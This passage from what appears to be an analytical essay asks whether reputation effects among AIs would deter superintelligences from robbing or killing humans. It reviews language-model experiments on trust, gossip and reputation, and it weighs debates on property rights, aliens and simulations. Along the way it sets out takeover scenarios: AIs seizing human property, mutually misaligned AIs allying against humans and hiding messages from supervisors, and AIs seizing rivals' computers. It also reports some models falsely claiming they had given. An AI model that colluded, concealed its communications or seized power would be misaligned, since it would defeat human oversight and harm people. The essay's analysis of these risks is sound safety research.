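GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a much larger share of their checks at D's puzzle after D's early mistake. GPT-5.1's share rose from 7% when it had no memory to 48% after the mistake, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 3% to about 28%. The two Claude models aimed about a quarter of their checks at D in both cases. Chen describes them as re-checking the whole team.

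The contrast is less sharp when each model is compared with its own behavior in games where D was always right. In those games, Claude Opus 4.6 aimed only 12% of its checks at D, so the share doubled after D's mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro also checked innocent teammates much more often after the mistake, about 2 times per game, compared with about 0.6 when D was always right. These estimates multiply its average number of checks by the share aimed at teammates other than D.

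If observers react to one AI's betrayal by trusting every AI less, the betrayer bears only part of the loss. Suspicion that fell on the betrayer alone would do more to deter an AI from robbing humans. However, an AI that expected to suffer for another AI's crime would have a reason to stop it.

### Two failures together or apart

Chen also compared two ways of arranging two mistakes. In one, D was wrong in games 1 and 2, and in the other, in games 1 and 5. The shares of checks aimed at D in the games where it was right were:

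| Model | Wrong in games 1 and 2 | Wrong in games 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 57% | 24% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 53% | 37% |

Both models therefore singled out D after two failures in a row, but not after one. They shifted checks from the other agents to D rather than checking more overall. When the failures were further apart, Sonnet treated D much as it did after a single failure, even though the second failure was more recent.

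An observer that only counted failures would not behave like this. Chen suggests that the models carry a simplified story from one game to the next, in which two failures in a row mean that D is unreliable, while scattered failures look more like accidents. The models keep a running summary of earlier games, so a pattern that is easy to put into words may last longer.

The comparison is slightly unfair because the right-hand column averages nine games, three of which came before the second failure. Correcting for this might narrow the gap for Opus but couldn't close it for Sonnet.

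D's earlier record also mattered. In another version, D was right three times before failing twice. In the last three games, GPT-5.1 aimed 92% of its checks at D, compared with 82% when the two failures came first. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 43% and 21%. For these two models, as for eBay buyers, failure seems to do more damage to an established record than to a new one. But Claude Opus 4.6 aimed a smaller share of its checks at D after a good start, 39% compared with 55%.

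If observers thought this way, a single takeover might do less damage to an AI's reputation than several smaller thefts in quick succession. That would be a strange way to judge a takeover, and superintelligences should be able to remember the details instead of a summary.

### A mistake is not a betrayal

D gained nothing from its mistakes, so the models had to judge whether it was reliable at arithmetic, not whether it would take advantage of them. How someone responds to a colleague's errors may not predict how they would respond to a colleague who steals.

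The models were also participants rather than outside observers. D's wrong answers could kill them, so they had a direct interest in checking, and they couldn't refuse to deal with D because they always needed the answer to its puzzle. The experiment measured how much more inspection they paid for when they had to keep dealing with an unreliable partner. States that add safeguards to a treaty with an untrustworthy ally are in a similar position.

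Too much suspicion reduced survival. Across all the versions with failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.6 checks per game and survived 44% of the time, while GPT-5.1 made 1.9 and survived 84% of the time. Almost all of Flash's deaths happened because nobody volunteered a password. An observer that distrusts everyone after a betrayal may lose more than the betrayer does, which makes broad and lasting distrust less likely among agents that calculate well.

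### Gossip among self-interested models

Gossip can inform agents who weren't present at a betrayal. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes studied cooperation among language-model agents in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). According to Zhu and colleagues, those agents had central access to information about each other's interactions and played games with a fixed end, in which cooperation isn't an equilibrium.

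Zhu and colleagues instead gave language models the donation game from their formal analysis, in which no pair meets twice. They instructed every agent to maximise its own long-term payoff. In the version with gossip, the recipient saw what the donor did and then wrote a public message about it, choosing among five tones that included praise and criticism. Later donors could read all the messages. When the game had no fixed end, the agents gave at these rates:

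| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o Mini** (chat) | 36% | 99% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat** (chat) | 0% | 94% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** (chat) | 0% | 94% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** (chat) | 8% | 60% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner** (reasoning) | 0% | 100% |
| **o4-mini** (reasoning) | 0% | 98% |
| **Kimi-K2-Instruct** (reasoning) | 0% | 73% |
| **Qwen3-235B-Instruct** (reasoning) | 0% | 69% |

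Gossip increased giving for every model, and six of the eight gave nothing without it. This is the clearest laboratory evidence that AI agents can cooperate because of what others will hear about them, even when they are not instructed to be kind.

But Zhu and colleagues ran each version only five times, and each agent made only about four decisions as a donor. Some of the averages also come from runs with very different results. Qwen3's 69% has a standard error of 24 percentage points, which is only possible if some runs ended in nearly universal giving and others in nearly universal refusal. The theory allows both outcomes even with gossip, and the same model apparently reached both with the same instructions and information.

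The models may have been reproducing the right answer from their training data, since economists and biologists have written a great deal about this game. Some versions of the prompt even explained the equilibrium. Zhu and colleagues varied this part of the prompt and found that the explanation helped some weaker models but wasn't the main reason for cooperation. They couldn't remove what the models had learned in training.

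### Chat models and reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did not give more than chat models once gossip was available. The four chat models averaged 87% and the four reasoning models 85%. The two groups differed mainly when giving didn't benefit the giver.

Without gossip, none of the reasoning models gave, while two of the chat models sometimes did. When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused even with gossip, as the theory predicts, but some chat models still gave at high rates. The reasoning models seem to have based their choices on whether giving would benefit them, while the chat models often gave regardless.

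Zhu and colleagues also changed the discount factor. Giving generally increased when later payoffs counted for more, and the reasoning models responded most strongly. In their written reflections, cooperative agents mentioned reputation and future rewards, while agents that refused to give tended to focus on the immediate loss and on how the recipient could never repay them.

A superintelligence would presumably be at least as good as these models at recognizing its own interests. This supports the reputation argument, because it would understand that a betrayal could lose it future partners, but it would also notice when a betrayal would not. The chat models' habit of giving without a reward would protect humans better, but that habit was weaker in models that reasoned more.

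In their gossip, most models praised donors who gave. After a refusal, reasoning models mostly criticised the donor, while chat models mostly wrote neutral comments. Criticism is more useful to later donors deciding whom to avoid.

### Ostracism and lies

To test whether the group could protect itself, Zhu and colleagues added a greedy agent that always refused to give and never gossiped. The other agents gave to it less and less as it refused more of them and bad reports about it accumulated.

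Ostracism is easy in this game because a donor that refuses the greedy agent keeps what it would have given away. The experiment shows that models pass on and use reports of bad behavior, but not that they would give up a profitable partner to punish it.

In another test, two agents always refused to give, praised each other and falsely accused the honest agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the liars. The honest agents compared the public reports with their own experience and became less willing to give to agents that had refused them.

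Zhu and colleagues then let donors report on their own behavior, which made lying even easier. Strong reasoning models mostly gave and reported truthfully. Some weaker models refused to give but claimed they had, and they ended up with lower long-term payoffs. Lying might have worked better for a liar more capable than its audience, such as a superintelligence that had already overtaken its peers.

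Agents must also understand reports in the same way. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the written messages with a 1 or a 0 and didn't say which meant good, cooperation fell sharply. Even after they explained the code, several models did worse than with ordinary language. Unlike a single digit, a written message can explain whether a refusal was selfish or justified. Superintelligences could easily agree on a code, but it would be harder for them to agree that robbing humans deserves a bad rating.

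In all these tests, the agent that did not receive a gift survived and could tell everyone. If an AI killed its victims and nobody else saw it, other agents would be in much the same position as the eight models tested without gossip, six of which never gave.

### Responding to a score, and to being watched

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) separated two effects that a reputation system needs. Agents must treat others according to their records, and they must behave better when their own conduct is recorded. The researchers tested five small open-weight models in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the cap game.

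The researchers gave each model its opponent's public score, from −5 to 5, and a short history consistent with that score. Past cooperation raised the score and past defection lowered it. Half the time, the researchers also told the model that future opponents would see its choice, and the rest of the time that its choice was anonymous.

| | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
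| **Extra cooperation with high-scoring opponents, compared with low-scoring ones** | 53 points | 37 points |
| **Extra cooperation when the choice was public** | 12 points | 4 points |

The figures are differences in percentage points. Both groups responded strongly to the other player's reputation. In a single anonymous round, a selfish player would have defected regardless of the opponent's score. The models seem to have followed a rule of being good to those who had been good, which they could have learned from human writing.

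The models responded much less to being watched, although the reputation argument depends on a potential betrayer responding to it. Even among the reasoning models, an audience raised cooperation by only 12 points. When nobody was watching, they sometimes cooperated less with an opponent scoring 5 than with one scoring 4. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models were exploiting the most trustworthy partners, though the difference was small.

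In longer games, the instruction-tuned models were easy to exploit. Jung and colleagues had each model play 30 rounds against opponents that used either a generous or an extortionate strategy. Reasoning models cooperated 29 points more with the generous opponents, while instruction-tuned models cooperated almost equally with both. One instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B, tended to cooperate more after the opponent had cheated it.

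A short reminder could change this for a reasoning model. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B that the best move in one round might not lead to the highest total, the gap between its cooperation with generous opponents and with extortionate ones grew from 53 to 80 points. The same reminder had no effect on the instruction-tuned model they tried. Qwen3-8B could evidently take the future into account but often didn't, and a superintelligence would have little need for such a reminder.

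These models are small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. With only three reasoning models and two instruction-tuned ones, differences between the groups may just reflect the particular models in them.

### How models judge those who punish

An observer may hesitate to punish a betrayer if doing so would damage its own reputation. Wei and colleagues therefore asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to label players' actions in their three-person common-pool game as good or bad. Each prompt described one player's action and gave the standing, good or bad, of all three players. The researchers called the actions X and Y so that words like "cooperate" wouldn't influence the answer, and asked about each situation 50 times.

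When given only the rules of the game, both models nearly always approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding. The partners' standing made little difference. This is close to image scoring, under which punishers lose their own good reputation.

Wei and colleagues then gave the models one of two background prompts. One described what successful rules for judging have in common. The other explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free riding, and that withholding could sometimes be acceptable. With either prompt, the models were more willing to approve of withholding, particularly when both partners were in bad standing. When exactly one partner was in bad standing, they approved in only a minority of cases.

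The most relevant case is a project with exactly one bad partner. Suppose one superintelligence has robbed humans, and two others in good standing must decide whether to work with it. Under the most robust rules in Wei and colleagues' mathematical analysis, the other two should stop contributing. But if they expected their peers to judge them as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, they would risk their own reputations by stopping.

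But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were answering as moral judges of others, and might act differently themselves. In the gossip experiment, agents instructed to look after their own payoffs did withhold gifts from a persistent defector. Companies also train such models to be agreeable to people, which may have made them reluctant to approve of punishment. There is little reason to expect superintelligences with other aims to judge in the same way.

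### Small prizes, shared goals and surviving victims

Cheating in these experiments gained players little compared with what they could still earn afterward. A seller in the student market gained 20 cents by keeping a buyer's money, while each later sale was worth 15 cents. In the groups of four, a defector gained 5 points once and could lose 15 in every later period. By contrast, an AI that could take everything humans own might gain many times what it earned from a round of trade with its peers.

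Researchers can't offer students a prize like that, but they could easily write one into a prompt for a language model. It's unclear whether the result would be informative, since a model may not treat a million points as a person would treat a million dollars.

The players also had the same kind of goal as their victims. The students all wanted money, the models in the gossip experiment were all instructed to maximise their own payoffs, and the models in the escape game all had the goal of getting out with their coins. None of these experiments included agents with radically different goals, such as one that valued only mathematical proofs and another that valued only factories, so they can't show whether an observer would learn anything from the betrayal of a party whose goals were so unlike its own.

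Finally, no betrayal could leave the victim unable to respond. Cheated students stayed in the game, and cheated models could complain. Cheating also didn't make a player stronger than the others, whereas an AI that robbed humanity might become stronger than its peers.

An experiment with language models could test this question more directly. Researchers could give several strong agents different goals, and add weak agents that a strong one could rob and permanently remove from the game. The other strong agents would see the robbery and then decide whether to continue their profitable trade with the robber. In a second version, the robber would remove a strong agent instead. If the observers stopped trading with the robber only in the second version, their distrust would depend on who the victim was, and the need for a good reputation among strong agents would do little to protect weak ones.

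## Arguments about AIs that betray humans in view of other AIs

Until someone runs such an experiment, predictions of how AIs would react to a betrayal of humans have to rest on arguments about what AIs would want and what they could lose. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, has given one of the fullest defences of the view that humans would be safe. He wants the law to let AIs earn wages, own property and make contracts once they have goals that persist from one situation to the next. His argument doesn't require these AIs to like humans or to need human labour. It runs as follows:

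1. An AI that owns land, shares or machines wants to keep them, and wants to spend its income on things that others make.
2. Both depend on a general belief that property is safe. Owners who expect to lose what they have stop working and investing, which leaves less to buy.
3. If AIs seized everything humans own, each AI would have to wonder whether it was next.
4. Each AI would therefore lose something by the seizure, even if nobody ever touched its own property.
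5. If that loss is larger than its share of the proceeds, even an AI that cares only about paperclips does better by leaving humans alone.

Hanson had compared living among far more capable robots to retiring abroad. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need a country whose people obey the law, and need much less for those people to share their values. Humans could likewise live off their savings. Hanson didn't explain why the robots would keep applying their law to humans. Assadi's explanation, like Grace's earlier one, is that the robots would fear being the next to lose the law's protection.

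### Alaska and War Communism

The private and state property in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and would easily win a war if the Alaskans resisted. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks they don't take the property mainly because nobody would feel their own property was safe afterwards. This is plausible because the gain would be only about $3,000 for each of the other Americans, if divided equally. Americans own well over $100 trillion, so a 1% fall in the value of everything else would cancel that gain.

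The same calculation applies to AIs. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth, and seizing it destroys a fraction *f* of the value of everything, because frightened owners invest less. The AIs together held 1 − *h* before and hold 1 − *f* afterwards, so they lose if *f* is greater than *h*. If humans own half of everything, the seizure has to destroy more than half of all value to deter the AIs, but if humans own 1%, destroying a little over 1% is enough. Assadi expects AIs to end up owning most property, because they will earn more and invest it. Humans would then become safer as their share of wealth shrank, and would be least safe if AIs became strong enough to rob them while they still owned most of the world.

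Assadi cites War Communism as evidence that *f* can be large. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and banned private trade. According to Assadi, industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two thirds. Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people.

Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation can't explain the whole collapse. And the Bolsheviks took property from the people who grew the food and ran the factories, who then had little reason to continue. AIs that robbed humans living on rents and dividends would not discourage anyone from working.

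Japan's land reform after the Second World War may be a closer parallel. Under American occupation, the government made landlords sell most of the land they rented out, at fixed prices that inflation soon made almost worthless. Investment didn't collapse, and the economy grew rapidly over the next two decades. The landlords had mostly lived on rents, and the tenants who got the land had good reason to farm it well. This suggests that *f* could be small if the victims produce little and everyone can see where the seizures will stop.

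Assadi also thinks that large societies protect property because it is useful to them, not because humans have an instinct to respect it that AIs would lack. He notes that hunter-gatherers usually make a successful hunter share his kill, and have ridiculed, shunned and sometimes murdered hunters who refused. This makes it more likely that AIs would want property rights among themselves, but they could have those without extending them to humans.

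### Why would a useful AI fear being next?

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, objected that AIs could keep property rights only for agents that are still productive. He argued that property rights are valuable because they encourage useful agents to work and invest, so an AI with a job would have no reason to worry if unproductive agents lost theirs.

Assadi answered with three tiers of AI, A, B and C, all more capable than humans, with C the most capable. The A AIs do useful work today, but better AIs will eventually replace them. The A AIs will then own savings and produce nothing, like the humans. If AIs had established that anyone may rob those who produce nothing, the A AIs could expect to lose everything at that point. The B AIs have the same worry if progress continues, and so does any AI that hopes to stop working one day and enjoy its wealth.

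If this is right, observers can be alarmed without learning anything about the robbers' character. They can also punish the robbers without making a sacrifice, because an AI that invests less or demands higher wages out of fear protects itself and also hurts the robbers. AIs that share an economy with humans would almost certainly notice the robbery. Assadi's argument therefore avoids several difficulties that the reputation argument meets elsewhere, as long as AIs do expect to become obsolete.

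This argument has a problem if some AIs will never become obsolete. If the C AIs are as good as AIs can ever be, they lose nothing under a rule that lets the strong rob the useless. The B AIs can foresee that C will take their property whether or not they spared the humans, so they gain nothing by sparing them, and neither do the A AIs. Cooperation breaks down as it does in a repeated game with a known last round. Filan suggested that AI design might eventually reach such a limit, and Assadi replied that it seemed far away. He added that tastes and ways of running companies would keep changing even then, so an AI might never be sure of staying useful.

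Assadi also thinks the best AIs might still depend on the others. In Filan's example, the best AIs do 60% of the work, weaker ones do 40%, and humans do none. If the best AIs robbed the humans, the weaker ones might go on strike. Filan pointed out that the best AIs could then kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which makes conquest more tempting for an AI than for a human. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could destroy their computers first. He also expects small, cheap models to remain the best choice for simple jobs, so the conquerors would have to replace the ones they killed. Both agreed that nobody knows how easy it will be to protect computers from sabotage.

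Some AIs might expect upgrades to keep them useful forever. Assadi asks why humans couldn't have upgrades too. Filan thinks humans would be harder to upgrade, since engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade and nobody designed the human brain.

Even if robbing humans is a bad idea for every AI, one might try it. Suppose each of 100 AIs independently has a 0.5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is about 39%, and if one does, the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this possibility "somewhat concerning", but suggested that AIs might police each other to protect the system.

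### Hens, mice and ice cream

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs would distinguish between themselves and humans when deciding whose property to respect. A farmer's neighbours don't consider him a thief for taking his hen's eggs, and they don't start locking up their own. Similarly, two AIs could agree on what belongs to each of them and respect that agreement perfectly. They would have no reason to add that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who couldn't defend it. The AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds, in which case they would have little need to study how a prospective partner had treated humans.

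Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and let the mice make all the big decisions by running across a board with options written on it. They don't claim to know how or when this arrangement would end, but they are confident that the humans in the city would soon hold almost all the power.

The hen comparison shows that observers need not take a robbery of humans as a sign of how the robber would treat them, but it doesn't rule out that they would. The farmer's neighbours know that they will never become hens, whereas an AI may well expect to become obsolete. So the comparison works if AIs rob humans for being human, but not if they do it because humans are useless.

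Assadi also replies, following Grace, that people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Humans do understand offers. Filan answers that superintelligences might deal with each other in ways humans couldn't grasp, which would put humans in the ants' position. Assadi responds that a man who sells ice cream on a beach may never understand how Amazon is organised, but Amazon doesn't rob him. In Assadi's view, people get whatever property rights they can understand, provided that both sides started out under the same law.

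But Amazon operates under a government stronger than it is. The ice cream seller's safety shows that a company can be far more sophisticated than its neighbours and still respect their property, but it isn't evidence about what Amazon would do if nobody could stop it.

Filan then raised the harder case of animals. They can't understand shares or leases, but many of them arguably understand not wanting to be killed, and people kill them anyway. Anyone who expects superintelligent AI has some reason to set a better example, because future AIs will know how humans treated weaker creatures. Filan's impression is that people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than other people, but that most still aren't. Assadi replied that animals don't respect a rule against killing either, and that most people have never considered how AIs might judge them, whereas AIs will know from the start that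 stronger AIs may follow. His second reply doesn't apply to people who work on AI risk, although they may reasonably doubt that their diet will influence any AI. Filan's impression is only casual evidence, but it suggests that agents can foresee being overtaken and still not treat the weak any better.

### Would AIs with different goals join forces?

Some people hope to control powerful AIs by playing them off against each other, since AIs with different goals would have no loyalty to one another. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that this would fail because the AIs could negotiate with each other much faster than with humans.

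The essay compares humans to a tribe that finds two rival colonial powers in its territory and offers to help one against the other. The offer is sensible, and the power that receives it considers it seriously. But the two powers talk to each other far more often than either talks to the tribe. By the next meeting, each knows what the tribe is planning, and the rival has made a better offer. The two powers divide the territory between them, although they hate each other more than they hate the tribe.

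AIs might have additional ways to reach a deal. They could hide messages from human supervisors in ordinary text. They might also reason so similarly that each could predict the other's actions without any message. They could divide the proceeds by building a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals.

If all the powerful AIs joined such a deal, none would be left outside it to observe the betrayal. The AIs in the deal would only have to trust each other to share the proceeds.

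But rival powers don't always reach such a deal. For much of the eighteenth century, the Iroquois kept considerable independence by balancing Britain against France. British and French diplomats could easily talk to each other, but each government feared what the other would do with more territory. The Iroquois lost most of this leverage when France gave up its colonies on the North American mainland in 1763. AIs that feared each other might similarly leave resources with humans rather than let a rival get half of them, though only while the rivalry lasted.

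A reader of the essay objected that AIs that partly shared human aims would be natural allies, with humanity as their common ground. The others might then form an opposing alliance out of necessity, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. The first alliance could save humans, but it would do so because its members cared about them, so reputation would play little part.

### Reputation, law and trade with humans

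In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an earlier AXRP interview, Filan asked whether reputation alone could keep humans and AIs honest in small deals. Salib, a law professor, agreed that reputation matters a great deal, but thinks it builds on law. Someone who buys a $6,000 battery from an unfamiliar seller on Amazon looks at the ratings, but also knows he can sue if the battery never arrives. Salib said reputation works without law mainly in small, close communities, where the same people deal with each other repeatedly over small amounts. He cited *Order Without Law*, legal scholar Robert Ellickson's book about how neighbours settle disputes.

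A handful of superintelligences might resemble such a community, because the same few parties would keep meeting, and that favours reputation as a way to keep each other honest. But the stakes would be large if they included everything humans own, and humans might not count as members of the community. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect an economy with advanced AIs to be complex and impersonal, which would make formal law more important than it is today.

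Salib and Goldstein, like Assadi, would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue. Under current law, an AI belongs to a company, which will probably shut it down or retrain it if it has the wrong goals. In their model, this puts humans and a capable AI in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by trying to destroy the other. A peace treaty wouldn't solve this, because no court would survive a war to enforce the treaty. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as an exchange of computing time for a medical discovery. Each contract makes both sides a little richer, and a war would prevent all later ones. Peace is therefore the better choice as long as both sides expect profitable trade to continue.

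The prospect of losing trade with its victims deters the AI in this model, so no observers are necessary. But humans must have something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AIs were better at everything. Suppose a lawyer who charges $2,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant who charges $300 an hour would take an hour. She gains $700 by hiring the accountant and billing a client for the half hour. An AI might likewise pay humans to clean its server rooms so that it could use its own computing power for something more valuable.

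This doesn't guarantee that humans could live on their wages. Filan added that explaining a job to a human might take an AI more effort than doing it. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would do little good once AIs no longer gained anything from human labour. If both sides could see that moment coming, they would have a reason to attack before it came.

Assadi's argument is meant to work even after that moment. It could protect humans who had nothing to sell, but only if other AIs felt threatened by the robbery. He also expects property rights to improve AIs' values, which Salib and Goldstein take as given. A company could recover its costs only by building AIs that wanted to give it part of their wages, so it would have a commercial reason to get their values right.

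### An AI that keeps promises for their own sake

An AI might honour a deal with humans simply because it had promised to, even if nobody else would ever know. *Honorable AI* proposes a plan based on this possibility. Humans would look for an AI of roughly human ability and exceptional integrity, and offer to let it become a superintelligence. In return, it would promise to prevent anyone else from building one for 1,000 years, and then to leave half the universe's resources to humans.

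The plan requires an AI that never lies and can make itself into an agent that will carry out its decisions. The AI doesn't have to care about humans. If humans ask whether it will keep the deal, it can only answer with a truthful yes or no. It prefers the deal to remaining confined, so it commits itself to keeping its side and then truthfully says yes.

Honesty is much simpler than the full range of human values, so we might expect more kinds of mind to have it. *Honorable AI* also says that some people would keep such a promise to very strange aliens, but that most probably would not. It suggests choosing a suitable person by reading what the candidates have written about similar dilemmas.

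Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic, and doubt that training would give an AI the human sense of honour. An AI might acquire some preference connected with promises, but they expect it to be very different from real promise-keeping, so the AI could satisfy it in ways that were useless to humans. Humans would also have trouble telling honest AIs from dishonest ones, since both would make the same promise. Even an honest AI would be bound only by what it had promised, so if humans left something out of the deal, the AI could take it without breaking its word.

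Even so, the existence of honest AIs could strengthen the reputation argument. Observers used to AIs that kept their promises to everyone would lose more trust in an AI that robbed humans than they would if they expected AIs to be honest only with the strong.

### How many AIs, and how quickly do they gain power?

Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that a single AI, or a closely coordinated group, quickly outgrows the whole economy and no longer needs anyone else. His optimism therefore depends on his low estimate of the probability of such a software intelligence explosion.

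The estimate starts from a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that doubling their efficiency doubles the speed of research. If *r* is 2, doubling total effort makes research four times as fast. Each doubling of total effort requires twice as much work as the one before, so it takes half as long. If *r* is 0.5, research becomes only 1.4 times as fast, and each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before. Successive doublings take less and less time if *r* is above 1, and more and more if it is below.

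Assadi thinks there is about a 50% chance that *r* has been above 1 for AI in recent years, but he calls the estimates of *r* extremely noisy. The most reliable estimate, from the chess program Stockfish, is also the lowest. He adds that recent progress has depended on more chips and data as well as better software. In a software intelligence explosion, the supply of chips would be fixed and AIs would have to produce all new data themselves. Research would probably bring smaller returns under those conditions, so he lowers his 50% estimate to 5–10%.

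He last edited his essay in January 2026, and some later evidence suggests this is too low. Salib and Goldstein think the latest reasoning models suggest progress is speeding up. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that the length of tasks that AIs can complete successfully half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019.

Other considerations favour Assadi. Companies bought far more chips over the same period, so progress did not come from software alone. Salib and Goldstein also cite Salib's argument that AIs with their own goals would have reasons not to improve themselves rapidly.

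METR's figures don't measure *r* with a fixed supply of chips. Much of the faster progress may depend on the extra chips, so it is only a weak reason to go somewhat above 5–10%.

Assadi expects gradual progress to help humans also because AIs' abilities will remain uneven for a long time. When he wrote his essay, AIs could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. While such gaps last, he expects AIs and humans to need each other and their property to become thoroughly mixed.

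But slow progress doesn't guarantee many independent observers. Grace notes that three agents with as much power as everyone else combined could organise a takeover more easily than millions could. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce, partly because an AI that could easily coordinate with many copies of itself might no longer have a reason to keep the peace. If a billion AIs were all copies of three or four systems, there could be only three or four independent observers.

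### Is "human" a natural place to draw the line?

Agents who can't negotiate with everyone often settle on whatever arrangement they expect others to settle on, which game theorists call a focal point. Assadi regards secure property for everyone as the existing focal point. To rob humans without endangering themselves, AIs would have to move together to a different focal point, such as property for AIs only.

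Grace argued that a society neatly divided into humans and robots would be dangerous for the humans, because a robot that proposed to rob them could expect the other robots to join in. The robots would also have less reason to fear setting a precedent, because they could treat the robbery as a special case with an obvious place to stop. She therefore thought humans would be safer among a wide variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, all under the same laws.

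Assadi expects humans and AIs to work in the same organisations and compete against other mixed groups, which would blur the line between them. He points out that most natural divisions between people don't lead to war. But he thinks a law that denied rights to all AIs would sharpen the line by giving them a common grievance. Slave revolts have sometimes ended in massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804.

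However, blurring the line socially wouldn't remove the practical differences. Humans think slowly, can't be copied, and can't let others inspect their minds to prove they will keep a deal. AIs might decide to respect only the property of agents that can prove their trustworthiness. An obsolete AI could still pass that test, so it would have no reason to feel threatened if humans failed it. Assadi answers that some AIs would probably miss out on the next advance in coordination, just as humans had missed out on this one. An AI that expected further advances would have a reason to oppose any rule that excluded those left behind.

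An AI can have reason to refuse to rob humans even if it isn't sure how other AIs would interpret the robbery. They might treat it as permission to rob anyone who is useless, or as a special case. Suppose the AI thinks the first interpretation would give it a 50% chance of eventually losing everything, and the second would add no risk. If humans own 5% of all wealth, and the AI would get a proportional share of it, the AI does better by refusing to take part if it thinks the first interpretation is more than 10% likely. If humans own 30%, that chance has to be above 60%. The necessary chance is higher still if obsolescence is a long way off and the AI discounts the future.

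## Arguments about betrayals judged later by aliens or simulators

If one AI outgrows every rival on Earth, no other AI is left to be alarmed by what it does to humans. Assadi accepts that his defence fails in that case. Any remaining observers would be in other star systems or, if the AI is in a simulation, outside it.

The argument that such an AI might still spare humans runs as follows:

1. The AI can't rule out meeting other civilisations one day.
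2. It doesn't know in advance how strong they will be, what they will value or how they will make decisions.
3. They may find out how it treated the people who made it.
4. If it killed them, the others may consider it a danger, and attack it or refuse to deal with it.
5. The AI could keep humans alive with a minute share of its resources.
6. It can always kill them later, but it can't undo having killed them.

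The "grabby aliens" model, by Robin Hanson and colleagues, is one reason to take aliens seriously. Humans seem to have appeared early, since many stars will burn for trillions of years more. The model explains this by supposing that some civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light and take everything they reach, so new civilisations can arise only in places the expanding ones haven't reached yet. In the model, we don't see them because they are rare and their light has not reached us. If so, an AI expanding from Earth would eventually meet others, perhaps after hundreds of millions of years. The model relies on disputed assumptions about how typical humans are among intelligent observers, but an AI need only give it some weight for later judgement by aliens to be a consideration.

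Yudkowsky calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI collecting all the Sun's light would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it by leaving Earth its share. He doesn't find this reassuring. He compares it to asking Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion, which Arnault wouldn't hand over just because he would hardly miss it. The AI would need a reason to give up even that little sunlight, and concern for its reputation might be one.

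Suppose the AI sees a 1% chance of meeting observers who would shun a betrayer, and would lose 1% of its income from then on if they did. The expected loss is a ten-thousandth of that income, over 200,000 times what it would give up by leaving humans their sunlight. But if the meeting is 200 million years away and the AI's income stays constant, sparing humans is better for it only if it discounts the future by less than about 0.000006% a year. At 0.0001% a year, it would ignore a loss that far away.

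Sunlight is also only part of what an AI would give up by sparing humans. An AI that starts on Earth would want the mines and power stations there immediately, and it would expand more slowly if it left them to humans. Humans might build a second AI to oppose it. The first AI could prevent that by watching them closely, but they would then have much less freedom.

### Letters to future AIs

Several people have addressed arguments like this directly to future AIs. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) describes some early attempts. In 2007, J. Storrs Hall opened his book *Beyond AI* with a letter urging AIs to keep their consciences, which would help them cooperate with other AIs. The same year, Rolf Nelson promised that if humanity ever built a friendly AI, he would have it simulate the unfriendly ones that might have existed instead, and switch off any that destroyed humanity. An unfriendly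 AI could then never be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations.

Turchin's own message offers around 40 arguments, many of them about simulations. He puts the chance that the AI is in a simulation at 50% or more, the chance that such a simulation is testing its behaviour at 10%, and the chance that such a test is about whether it harms its creators at 10%. Multiplying these gives at least a 0.5% chance that the AI is being tested on how it treats its creators. He estimates that the AI could treat humans well using less than a millionth of its resources, so avoiding this risk of being switched off is worth at least 5,000 times the resources it would use.

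Donald Hobson objected that an AI that cares only about the real world should act as if its world is real, because nothing it does in a simulation would affect what it cares about. Turchin answered that alien AIs in the real world, or another AI built secretly on Earth, might eventually learn of the betrayal and trust the AI less in later deals. Elsewhere he proposes a bargain in which humans build the AI, the AI is good to them in return, and outside observers take this as evidence of its benevolence. He compares the observers' inference to judging people by how they treat pets, children or employees.

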